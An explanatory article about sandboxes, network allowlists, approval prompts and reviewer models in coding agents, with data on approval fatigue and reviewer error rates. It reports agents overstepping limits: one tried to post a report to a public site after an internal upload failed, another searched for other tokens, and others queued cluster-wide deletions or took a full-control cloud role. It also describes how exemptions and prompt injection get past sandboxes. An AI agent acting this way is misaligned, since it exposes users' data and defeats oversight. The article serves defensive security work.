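Researchers studied this behaviour in offices long before coding agents existed. For *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) collected 139 questionnaires about passwords and interviewed 30 people at two companies. The rules required people to use strong passwords, often a different one for each system, and to change them frequently. Half the questionnaire respondents wrote their passwords down (the other half left the question blank). One employee said they wrote their password down because they had to change it every month. Sasse's *Designing for the Human Element in Security* traces the research to the escalating cost of password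 resets at BT, the British telecoms company, where staff couldn't cope with the workload the policy created.

Adams and Sasse found that most employees were security-conscious as long as they saw a need, although security departments tended to regard those who got round the rules as careless. At the company where physical and computer security was poor and the threats were obvious, people took exemplary care of their own passwords. Employees got round rules that clashed with their work, and doing so lowered their regard for the organisation's other security measures, which could make them less likely to follow the useful ones.

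Beautement, Sasse and Wonham turned this observation into a model in *The Compliance Budget* (2008). They asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security policies. The main factors were the drawbacks and benefits that employees expected for themselves and perceived for the organisation. The paper proposes that each person has a limited budget of effort for security, which managers should plan as carefully as a financial one. Applied to a coding agent, the model implies that a developer who loses an hour to a misleading Docker error will be less patient with the next block, even if that block prevents a theft.

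Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users who reject security advice are often right to do so. In the paper's example, an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours cleaning up, which averages six minutes per user per year. A precaution that takes every user more than about one second a day therefore takes more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

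Herley argues that a precaution is worthwhile only if its cost is less than Δp × H, where Δp is how much it lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm each victim suffers. Security experts tend to talk about H, the worst case, while users respond to the average harm, which is far smaller when attacks are rare.

The same calculation applies to an allowlist. Suppose that blocked hosts take up five minutes of a developer's time every working day, or about 21 hours a year, and that the list lowers the yearly chance of a data theft by one percentage point. The list breaks even only if a theft does about 2,100 hours' worth of damage, roughly a year of one person's work. If the blocks instead take five minutes a day for the first two weeks and then stop, the developer loses 50 minutes in total, and the list breaks even at about 83 hours. The one percentage point is a guess,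 and the result depends heavily on it, but the comparison still shows that a list that keeps interrupting people is far harder to justify than one that takes some work at the start.

The calculation also combines losses that fall on different people. The developer loses the five minutes, while a stolen customer database mostly harms the employer and its customers. Herley describes a similar split in online banking, where customers had little reason to make an effort on security because banks refunded most fraud victims. Turning off a block may therefore make sense for the developer even when its benefits to the company well outweigh the lost time.

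*Comply or die is dead* (2013) examined 126 employees' reasons for breaking security policies and identified a perceived conflict between security and getting work done. *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews at a large multinational company and found that some employees, instead of obeying or ignoring the rules, made their own security arrangements, which the paper calls shadow security. The INNOQ developer who gave up on an IP-based firewall and built a private proxy did something similar, and ended up with a usable limit on network access.

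This research mostly concerns office workers and company policies, so it can't be used to predict how many developers will turn a sandbox off. The problem is probably worse for coding agents in one respect, because a developer can change a setting once, forget about it and work without the protection for months, while an employee who shares a password breaks the rule each time.

### Workarounds, from the smallest loss to the largest

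The workarounds differ greatly in how much protection they remove.

| Workaround | What the sandbox still limits | What it no longer prevents |
|---|---|---|
| A broad network rule, such as `*.example.com` | Files, and connections to all other hosts | Sending data to any host the rule covers |
| An exemption for one command | Every other command | Anything that command does with files or the network |
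| Full network access | Which files commands can change | Sending any file that a command can read to any host |
| No sandbox | Nothing | Anything the developer's account can do |

A broad allow rule is the mildest workaround because the sandbox still restricts everything else. However, the agent stops asking for permission once the rule is in place, so nothing reminds the user that the access exists. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how agents ask for permission, observes that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts.

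In Claude Code, a rule that allows a shell command without asking can also let it run outside the sandbox. When a sandboxed command fails, the agent may retry it outside the sandbox, and according to Anthropic, an existing rule that matches the command approves the retry too. So if a developer stops the approval prompts by allowing every Python command, Python scripts that fail inside the sandbox can also run outside it without approval. The June figures are therefore somewhat relevant to network blocks, at least for people who use the sandbox. Auto mode sets aside the broadest rules. In other modes, the developer can add a rule that requires approval for every attempt outside the sandbox, or turn such attempts off.

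The risk of an exemption depends on what the agent can make the command do. For example, `docker compose` starts whatever a configuration file in the project describes, so the agent can edit that file inside the sandbox and then run the exempted command outside it. An exemption for Python removes almost as much protection as turning the sandbox off, because the agent can write and run any script. When a tool needs only one more folder or host, Anthropic recommends adding that folder or host to the sandbox's rules instead of exempting the tool.

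Exemptions can also be frustrating enough that users widen them. Claude Code exempts a line of shell commands only if every command in it matches, so that other programs don't leave the sandbox along with an exempted tool. Apache Magpie tested this with `gh` on a Mac. `gh pr view 12` runs outside the sandbox and works. If the agent shortens the output with another program or saves it to a file, the whole line stays inside, and `gh` fails again. Even a backtick in the text of a comment has this effect. The exemption seems to the developer to work at random, and widening the pattern to cover more commands is an obvious next step.

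With full network access, the write limits still apply, so a malicious library can't change the developer's startup files. But the library can send out anything it can read, which by default is most of the computer. Claude Code's bypass mode gives nearly the same access even with the sandbox on, because it ignores the allowlist by default. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent can also rerun it outside without anyone's approval. The sandbox then restricts only the commands that the agent doesn't try to rerun outside it.

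Without a sandbox, the remaining protections are the model's judgement and any approval requests the user has kept. Codex users have to choose Full Access to remove the sandbox, but Claude Code runs without one unless the user turns it on.

### When the agent finds its own way round

Sometimes the agent picks the workaround itself. At Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer model blocked the attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next. If the second upload had gone through, the report would have leaked to the public.

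Anthropic doesn't explain why the first upload failed, so the case isn't evidence that a network block caused the detour. But the agent would have had the same reason to look for another route if a block had caused the failure, because it still had a report to deliver and the site accepted files. It behaved like the agent that hit a login error and searched for other access tokens.

An allowlist can even block a company's internal drive while leaving a riskier public site open. Ready-made lists include large public code hosts, because developers download libraries from them, but they can't include a company's private storage. Administrators can reduce the risk by allowing the internal destinations the agent is supposed to use and by denying sites where anyone can post, as OpenAI does with `pastebin.com` for its own staff.

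Apache Magpie instructs the agent not to work around blocked requests. If the project's container rules block a request, the agent must stop, tell the user and show the relevant log lines. It must not try another connection, leave the sandbox or switch to a way of working that the project forbids, such as running tests directly on the developer's machine. The agent may fail to follow these instructions, so they work best alongside a sandbox that also blocks the workarounds.

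### Friction that is worth its cost

Some blocks are worth keeping even though they annoy developers. Herley writes that "much, or even most" of the security advice that people ignore is beneficial, and warns readers not to take the paper as encouragement to ignore it. The argument concerns precautions whose burden on users outweighs the harm they prevent. A stricter allowlist is easier to justify for an agent that handles customer records while reading strangers' bug reports than for one that works on a public hobby project, because theft is both more likely and more harmful. Herley recommends this kind of targeting, since a precaution for everyone has to take very little effort if few people are at risk.

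Docker is the clearest case where the convenience may not justify the risk. Anthropic suggests exempting the Docker commands a project needs from the sandbox, but Apache Magpie rejects this because the service behind those commands would expose the host's files. On a Mac, for example, Podman's default virtual machine can write to every user's home folder.

Magpie's maintainers built a gateway instead. It runs outside the sandbox and has the only connection to the container service. When the agent tries to start a container, the gateway checks the request and refuses it if, for example, the container would have access to the developer's SSH keys. When it refuses a request, it reports which rule the request broke. Ordinary container commands work, but some common build tools don't, because the gateway can't inspect their traffic. The testing tool for Apache Airflow, another of the foundation's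 projects, fails for three separate reasons.

Magpie accepts those failures. A developer who needs the Airflow tool can run it from an ordinary terminal, which takes extra time but leaves the decision with a person and gives the agent no lasting permission. Doing this once a week takes a few minutes, but a developer who works on Airflow all day would be interrupted constantly and would be better off with a virtual machine that has its own Docker service.

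People also put up with more when they understand the reason for a rule, as Adams and Sasse found at a company where the threats were obvious. A coding agent's user seldom sees an attack, so the error message has to give the reason for the block. From "Connection failed", a developer learns only that something is broken. If the message names the host and the rule, the developer can judge whether the agent had a good reason to connect to that host. An unexpected host may be the first sign of an attempt to send data out, whether by a library or through a hidden instruction.

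## How does a new source get approved, and for how long?

A developer asked to approve an unfamiliar host may have up to four options: refuse, allow the connection once, allow the host for the session, or allow it permanently. Coding agents offer different sets of these options, and a plain "yes" can last for one connection in one product and for weeks in another.

### One request, from block to answer

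Suppose a payment test fails with error 4012, and the developer asks the agent to fix it. The payment company explains the error on `docs.example.com`, which isn't on the allowlist, so the agent's `curl` command can't fetch the page without approval.

In Claude Code's manual mode, the command waits while the developer decides. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, "Yes" allows the host for the rest of the session. "Yes, and don't ask again" saves a rule that also covers future sessions. The May documentation also listed an "allow once" answer, but the October version doesn't list one for this mode.

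If the developer refuses, `curl` fails. The agent may then ask to rerun the command outside the sandbox, in a request titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". Approving this request would undo the refusal, because outside the sandbox the command can connect to any host.

Codex pauses its turn until someone answers an approval request, as OpenAI's *Unlocking the Codex harness* explains. When Codex's filtering proxy manages the network, each request is about a host, and OpenAI's *Codex App Server* lists the possible answers as accept, accept for the session, decline and cancel. According to a February 2026 change note in *codex-rs*, Codex's source code, accepting once covers every request already waiting for the same host, protocol and port. Two connections to one site and one to another therefore raise two requests instead of three. Accepting for the session also covers later requests. A further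 change, *feat(core): persist network approvals in execpolicy (#12357)*, let Codex save a decision to allow or deny a host as a permanent rule.

By default, Codex turns the network off and has no host allowlist. The developer approves a command that needs the network, and the approval does not limit which hosts the command can contact.

The coding agent Cursor has a similar mismatch between its requests and its domain list, so it can ask the user for approval even when a command needs only a listed domain. A reply in the forum thread *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working* explains that Cursor's model requests network access without naming a domain. If the user's settings allow only listed domains, that request is broader than the settings permit, so Cursor asks for approval before the command starts.

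NVIDIA's OpenShell immediately blocks a connection to an unapproved host and adds the request to a panel of pending entries, where a person can approve or reject it, according to *Approve network requests*. Approval adds the host to the running policy, and the agent presumably has to try again.

| | Claude Code, manual mode | Codex, with its filtering proxy | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the request is open | The command waits | The turn pauses | The connection has already failed |
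| Shortest approval | The session | Requests already waiting for that host, protocol and port | The session |
| Permanent approval | A saved rule for the host | A saved rule for the host | An entry in the sandbox's policy file |

In the last column, "session" means the sandbox's whole lifetime, including restarts. According to NVIDIA's *What's the best way to require human approval before an AI agent*, updated in June 2026, approvals in NemoClaw, an NVIDIA product built on OpenShell, disappear only when someone destroys the sandbox and creates a new one. An approval in a long-lived sandbox could therefore last for months.

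### The four dimensions of an approval

An approval can be narrow or broad in how long it lasts, which destinations it covers, what operations it permits, and who it applies to.

The destination can be one host or a wildcard that covers many, on one port or on all of them.

The operation is what a program may do at the destination, mainly whether it may only read or also write. The person approving a request can seldom choose between these. Codex's proxy does have a read-only "limited" mode, which blocks any HTTPS connection that the proxy can't decrypt, according to the *network proxy* notes. OpenShell can apply a read-only limit to a single rule. NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent from making arbitrary outbound* lists the host, port, calling program, HTTP method and path as parts of a NemoClaw rule.

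Duration runs from one connection or one command, through a session, to a rule that stays until someone deletes it.

The last dimension is what the approval covers, which can be a single command, every command in a project, or everything the user runs. The product often sets this without asking the user. Claude Code normally saves "don't ask again" in the project's local settings. If an administrator requires the sandbox, it saves the rule in the user's own settings instead, where it applies to every project, so a stricter company policy can make an individual approval broader. Permanently approving a host for `curl` also lets Claude Code's web-fetching tool fetch pages from that host, because Claude Code stores the approval as a rule for that tool too.

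Approving a command can also approve its network access. According to Codex's *network proxy* documentation, the proxy lets the surrounding program use earlier command approvals when deciding whether to allow a connection. For example, if the user has approved all `curl` commands for the session, the program can allow their connections without asking again.

For the page about error 4012, the narrowest and broadest approvals look like this:

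| Dimension | Narrowest | Broadest |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | The page `/errors/4012` on `docs.example.com`, port 443 | `*.example.com`, every port |
| Operation | GET | Anything, including uploads |
| Duration | One `curl` command | Until someone deletes the rule |
| Who it covers | That command | Every command in all the developer's projects |

The narrowest approval lets the agent read one page once. If that page links to another that explains how to retry a failed payment, the agent needs a second approval. The approved page could still contain hidden instructions.

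The broadest approval also lets the agent read the page, but it allows things unrelated to error 4012 as well. If the payment company runs a customer forum at `forum.example.com`, any command can post there. Six months later, in a different project that contains customer records, a malicious library could upload those records to the forum without triggering an approval request, because the approval the developer gave to look up an error code would still apply.

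None of the three products compared offers the narrowest approval as a single option. Codex can accept one group of connections, but its approval request doesn't let the developer choose a method or path. OpenShell's rules can specify both, but its approvals last as long as the sandbox. In auto mode, Claude Code comes close to the narrowest duration. When the sandbox is on, the agent lists the hosts each command needs, and the reviewer model assesses the command and hosts together. An approved list applies only to that command and expires when it finishes. If the command tries to reach an unlisted host, Claude Code refuses the connection, and the agent can resubmit the command with a longer list for review.

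Allowing only `docs.example.com` for the session would suit most developers here, because the agent can follow links within the documentation and the permission expires when the session ends. The developer could also ask the agent to try a cached web search first, which might make the approval unnecessary.

NemoClaw's Personal tier lets the agent connect to public hosts on ports 80 and 443 without an approval prompt. NVIDIA warns that the agent can therefore send workspace data or credentials to an arbitrary service.

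### What a request should show

The developer needs to know where the connection goes, which program is making it, why, and what data would leave. A request for the error page could look like this invented example:

```text
Destination:      docs.example.com, port 443 (not on the allowlist)
Program:          curl, started by the agent
Operation:        GET /errors/4012
Data sent:        no file or form data
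Agent's reason:   "look up error 4012" (not verified)
```

A request to upload 40 megabytes to the same host would look quite different, but the two would look identical if requests named only the host.

Existing approval requests include some of this information. Codex shows the host and protocol, and sometimes a reason and the command. OpenAI tells companies that build their own Codex interface not to rely on the command being meaningful to the user for network requests. OpenShell shows the host, port and requesting program, plus the HTTP method and path when available. Neither product's documentation lists the outgoing data among the details shown. A proxy that decrypts traffic could hold the outgoing request and show its method, path and size before forwarding anything.

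The program's name is useful only if it is accurate and specific. NemoClaw checks which file the process is running and compares a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, so malware can't pass as `curl` just by taking its name. This check doesn't help when a malicious package runs inside an interpreter such as Python, because the requesting program really is Python. In such cases the request should also show the command that started the program, so the developer can see that a connection to an unknown server came from `npm install` or the test suite.

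A developer who gets thirty requests a day won't study five lines of detail in each. Requests should probably show the host and any upload most prominently, since they determine where data could go.

### Why the agent's own reason is weak evidence

The agent's reason can be false, or sincere but wrong. In OpenAI's example of the malicious bug report, the agent could truthfully have said it was running a script to reproduce a bug, but that wouldn't have explained what the script did. The same problem arises whenever the agent installs a library it hasn't read.

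Prompt injection makes the problem worse because the attacker's text can supply both the instruction and a reason for it. A README might tell the agent to send a "compatibility report" to a certain server, and the agent may repeat that phrase when it asks for access.

Even without hostile instructions, an agent is not impartial about whether its actions should be approved. In a passage quoted by Claw Times, OpenAI's alignment researchers write that the main agent's training to complete the task creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome", and they give this as a reason for having a separate reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex's reviewer model gets the user's messages, the relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact action, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning.

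The agent's stated reason is still worth showing because it lets the developer notice a mismatch, such as "read documentation" given as the reason for uploading a file. The sandbox should label the reason as the agent's account and take the host, program and operation from its own records.

### Keeping the agent away from the list

If the agent can edit the allowlist, it can add a new source without anyone's approval. A malicious install script could add an attacker's server to the settings file, and the sandbox would then allow uploads to that server under an ordinary rule.

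Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from writing to its settings files, even inside a project folder that is otherwise writable. A rule that allows writing to a wider area doesn't lift this protection; only turning off file isolation does. Claude Code's own file-editing tools have a separate list of protected paths.

According to OpenAI, Codex's default mode makes the project's `.codex` folder read-only if the folder already exists. Users of the newer permission profiles can lose this protection by accident. OpenAI recommends basing a custom profile on a built-in one so that it inherits the built-in profile's protections.

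A stranger can also put settings into a repository before the developer downloads it. Codex loads a project's command rules only if the user trusts the project's `.codex` settings. In Claude Code, a repository's files can loosen some sandbox settings unless an administrator requires the sandbox or a narrower restriction applies. It is safer to read an unfamiliar repository's agent settings before opening it.

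The agent can safely suggest a rule as long as somebody else decides whether to add it. Codex sometimes proposes a rule that would allow similar commands in future, and OpenAI tells users to review the suggestion carefully. Where the person answers also matters. OpenShell's approval panel runs on the host, outside the sandbox, so a command inside the sandbox can't approve requests.

### When nobody is there to answer

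An agent may reach an unlisted host at two in the morning, in a scheduled run with no developer at the keyboard. It can then carry on without the host, stop, or leave the request for later. (A reviewer model could also answer, and the next section examines how well such models judge.)

The simplest policy is to refuse unlisted connections and let the agent continue with what it can do inside the sandbox. Codex does this without asking the user when the approval policy is `never`. In Claude Code, `strictAllowlist` makes the proxy refuse unlisted hosts immediately. Bypass mode alone is a poor substitute because it ignores the allowlist by default. A developer who wants a firm limit also has to turn off reruns outside the sandbox and make Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start.

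After a refusal, the agent may still fix the payment test by reading the library's source code. It may also guess what error 4012 means and produce a repair that passes the test for the wrong reason. The final report should therefore list every refused host, so the developer knows which sources the agent couldn't use. In February 2026, the developers of Codex's *network proxy* added the reason, host and port to its refusals to help the model choose a suitable next step.

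Stopping the agent is safer if it responds to refusals by trying other routes. When Codex's automatic review denies an action, Codex tells the agent to find a materially safer approach or to stop and ask the user, and not to seek the same result through a workaround. Codex interrupts the turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. The developer can later select a recent denial and approve that exact action for one retry, which the reviewer model still checks. The drawback of stopping is that one missing documentation page can end an overnight run.

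A queue keeps requests until the developer can review them. Codex pauses the run instead, which works well if the developer is away for ten minutes, but a run that pauses at 2 a.m. does nothing until morning. In OpenShell, the connection fails and the request goes on a pending list, so the agent can turn to something else and the developer can answer all the requests the next day. OpenShell also has a key that approves every pending entry at once, after a confirmation. This would be tempting after a long night, and it could approve an attacker's server along with ten documentation sites.

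For most unattended work, the best default seems to be for the sandbox to refuse the request and log it while the agent continues. The agent should stop if it can't do the task properly without the host, or if its requests keep being refused. Developers can prevent many refusals by running the task once while they are present and adding the hosts it needs to the allowlist. For runs that someone checks only occasionally, Codex has a granular policy that automatically rejects some kinds of request and still asks the user to approve others.

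### Should permanent approval be the easy choice?

Suppose a project needs six hosts that aren't on the allowlist, and the developer starts five sessions a day. If approvals last only for a session, the developer may have to answer 30 requests a day. If approvals are permanent, the developer answers six requests in total. Most of the 30 daily answers would repeat earlier decisions, which can lead to approval fatigue.

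OpenAI reports that users frustrated by frequent approval requests switch to Full Access. That weakens security much more than a permanent rule for one host, such as `docs.example.com`.

The case against easy permanent approval is that people grant it while thinking about the current task, but the rule also applies to later tasks with different data and perhaps different libraries. A developer in the middle of a repair may choose "don't ask again" just to avoid another interruption. Such rules can also be very broad. In OpenAI's internal data, a sizable minority of its users had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. Those rules covered commands, not hosts, so they don't show how carelessly people approve websites.

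Within OpenAI, according to the company's May account, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session, while administrators maintain the list of expected destinations. Users therefore don't have to make lasting decisions when an approval request interrupts their work. This works only if administrators add ordinary hosts quickly, and a developer working alone has no administrator.

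The two sides are easier to reconcile if permanent approvals aren't automatically broad. A product could offer "allow for this session" first, then offer a permanent rule when the developer approves the same host in a second or third session. That rule would cover only the exact host in the current project. The developer would have to open the settings to add a wildcard or a rule for every project. Codex already enforces part of this by rejecting broad wildcards such as `*` in saved network rules.

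Refusing a source permanently should be just as easy. If a library tries to send usage statistics on every run, a saved denial stops the repeated approval requests without granting access. But if the project needs that host months later, the denial can cause a puzzling failure unless the error message identifies the rule.

A permanent approval can also fail to save. On Linux, a Claude Code session that is killed abruptly can leave empty read-only files where the settings belong, so "don't ask again" has no lasting effect. Anthropic's `claude doctor` command lists the leftover files. Without that check, a developer who keeps getting the same request might conclude that only a wildcard will stop it.

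## Who judges requests better, a person or a second model?

Developers know what they wanted the agent to do, but they pay less attention as approval requests pile up. A second model can review the requests without getting tired, though it has to work out from the conversation what the developer wanted. Claude Code and Codex both offer a reviewer model, and much of the evidence about how well these reviewers perform comes from the companies that make the two tools.

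### What an approval rate shows

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, and notes that, by contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for their approval.

A high approval rate can result from approval fatigue, or from careful reading when nearly all the requests are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are unwise. A developer who reads every request and refuses exactly those 30 has the same 97% approval rate as one who refuses 30 at random, but the second developer lets through about 29 of the unwise requests. OpenAI's reviewer model approves about 99% of the requests it receives, a higher rate than people do, but this doesn't prove that it is less careful.

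Plans are also an awkward comparison because a user may reject one for using the wrong library or doing more than they wanted, even if nothing in it is dangerous. A request to run the tests gives them much less to disagree with. Still, the 39% figure suggests that people read a proposal when it calls for their opinion.

Anthropic doesn't explain why the approval rate rose from 93% to 97%. Users may have stopped reading the requests, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. Telling these apart requires showing users commands known to be dangerous and counting how many they refuse.

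### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic reported an experiment of this kind in August. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

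The testers stopped 143 of 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The reviewer model in Claude Code's auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the other counts follow by subtraction.

| | Reviewer model stopped it | Reviewer model allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
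| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the reviewer model could have vetoed a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the model would have stopped alone, and the person would have had to answer every prompt.

People caught only six of the 116 commands that the reviewing model wrongly allowed. At their average rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16, so the commands the model missed were probably harder for people to catch too.

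People stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue explains only part of the result, since even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Prompting people less often might bring them back to 17%, but that would still be a poor defence.

The artificial setting could bias these figures in either direction. The testers had none of their own work to lose if a folder was deleted, and they were paid to complete a session, which gave them a reason to keep it moving. They may be more careful on their own laptops. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and each encountered a dangerous command within a single session, so they had more reason to stay alert than a developer who goes months without seeing one.

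The choice of commands probably favoured the model. A tester or a model can recognise a clearly dangerous command without knowing much about the project or what its owner intended. Many real requests are harder to judge, because the same deletion may be welcome in one project and disastrous in another. The article doesn't report how many harmless commands either judge refused, which matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have stopped all 1,053.

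Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, since the same article promotes auto mode and credits it with about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of changes) among business customers who adopted it. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't check how obvious they were. Still, a split of 800 to 6 is far too wide to be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that people who click through a long series of prompts miss obvious dangers, but weaker evidence about developers who carefully review a few important actions.

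### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode doesn't send everything to the reviewer model. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code handled each action in this order in September 2026:

1. If the action matches one of the user's own rules, that rule normally settles it, though auto mode sets aside the broadest ones.
2. Claude Code allows the agent to read files and to edit most files in the project.
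3. The reviewer model judges almost everything else, including shell commands and network requests.

In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote code host, selected those that matched a pattern and tried to delete them. Auto mode would block this, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user might have meant only the branches on their own computer.

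The reviewer model receives the user's request and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier" could lead it to a bad decision. Claude Code also withholds the results of the agent's tool calls, because a web page or file may contain hidden instructions aimed at the reviewer. If the agent follows an instruction in a file to post the project's passwords to a website, the reviewer receives only the user's request and the command, which is enough for it to refuse.

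Anthropic varied how much information the reviewer received. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since added the project's `CLAUDE.md` file, which contains standing instructions for the agent, to the reviewer's input and removed read-only lookups such as file searches.

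Because of this restriction, the reviewer can't tell whether an agent trying to cancel job `abc123` got that ID from a list of the user's own jobs or made it up.

The reviewing model works in two stages to save time and money. It first answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it approves the action, the action runs. Otherwise, it looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the quick check, so few need the slower one.

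When the reviewer refuses an action, Claude looks for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. An unattended run has no user to ask, so in March Claude Code ended the run at that point. By September, it refused the action and let the agent continue.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone types "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban, even if the agent decides the reason for it has passed. However, Claude Code doesn't store the ban as a rule, and may lose it when shortening a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

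For network requests from the sandbox, the September version reused an approval for a host and port until new content entered the conversation, then checked the host again. Rechecking makes sense because the new content may include a stranger's instructions, which could change what the agent does at a previously harmless host.

### False blocks and misses

Anthropic tested the March version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' work. The second was 52 overeager actions, also from real sessions, that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 attempts to send data out, which Anthropic generated, disguising many of them.

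| Test | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Generated data thefts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If a developer's agent takes 500 ordinary actions in a day, a false-block rate of 0.4% means two false blocks. The quick check alone would cause about 42. The agent usually finds another way, so a false block tends to lead to a retry instead of interrupting the developer.

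The second stage removes most of the false blocks by reversing the first stage's decisions, but it sometimes reverses a correct block too. This raises the miss rate for overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine of the 52 cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

When dangerous actions are rare, most blocks can be mistakes even if the false-block rate is low. An agent that takes 500 actions a day takes 10,000 in 20 working days. If ten of those were dangerous, the reviewer would stop about eight, miss about two, and wrongly block about 40 harmless actions, so five in six blocks would be mistakes. A developer who noticed this might start overriding blocks without reading them, which would bring back approval fatigue at the one point where a person still decides.

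In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer model had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorised the action. It found something that looked like permission and didn't check whether it covered the whole action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has asked for a pull request to be tidied, but hasn't mentioned a force push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

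Anthropic calls the 17% a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise use bypass mode and arguably a step back for people who carefully review every action. By September, Sonnet 5 had become the default reviewer and the list of blocked actions was much longer. The March rates are therefore for an older system, and the August article doesn't report a rerun of the tests.

### Results from real sessions and outside testers

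For its August article, Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded how much harm each action did and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode.

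Every session in the sample had raised a flag, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic tells people to review changes to production systems themselves, so manual sessions may have included more work that could cause serious harm. That could explain some of the gap even if both modes were equally safe.

In two of Anthropic's internal examples, the reviewer correctly blocked Claude. During one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs its programs, and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. In the other, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one refusal, though Anthropic doesn't report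 how many of those refusals were correct.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer more aggressively over two weeks by inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which gave the reviewer more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tried a separate set that Anthropic hadn't seen. The reviewer now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

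In the Trajectory Labs test, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is limited evidence for the reviewer, because the agents resisted almost all the attacks themselves and left it little to catch. In bypass mode, which has no reviewer, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the same generation of Claude models.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was more vulnerable. With Codex's reviewer model on, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded, compared with about 19% in Full Access mode. This comparison doesn't isolate the reviewer's effect, because Full Access also turns the sandbox off. Trajectory Labs tested Codex 0.144.5 as of 17 July, and Anthropic notes that a later version of the reviewer could change the result.

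### Codex reviews only what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, answers the approval requests that would otherwise go to a person, such as requests for blocked network access or file edits outside the permitted folders. Commands that the sandbox already allows run without review. OpenAI says that Auto-review changes the reviewer and gives the agent no new permissions.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
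|---|---|---|
| What it judges | Most shell commands and network requests, with or without a sandbox | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| The agent's visible messages | Withheld | Included |
| Results of the agent's tool calls | Withheld | Included where relevant |
| Looking things up | Claude Code adds some facts, such as whether a deletion would discard unsaved work | The reviewer can run read-only checks, but rarely does |

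Codex's reviewer has better evidence about which object a command affects, but hostile text in a tool result can reach it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, OpenAI, April 2026) reports that sessions with Auto-review stopped for a person roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval. It illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 without any review. Of the remaining 720, Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

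This result depends as much on the sandbox as on the reviewer, because the sandbox's fixed rules settled 93% of the actions. A project that needs many outside hosts would generate more requests for review, and Trębacz and colleagues note that the ratios depend on the environment and the sandbox's settings.

OpenAI tested Auto-review on requests that its own staff had approved in March, and Auto-review would have approved 99.1% of them. This rate measures convenience more than safety. If some staff were approving requests by reflex, agreeing with them isn't a sign of good judgement.

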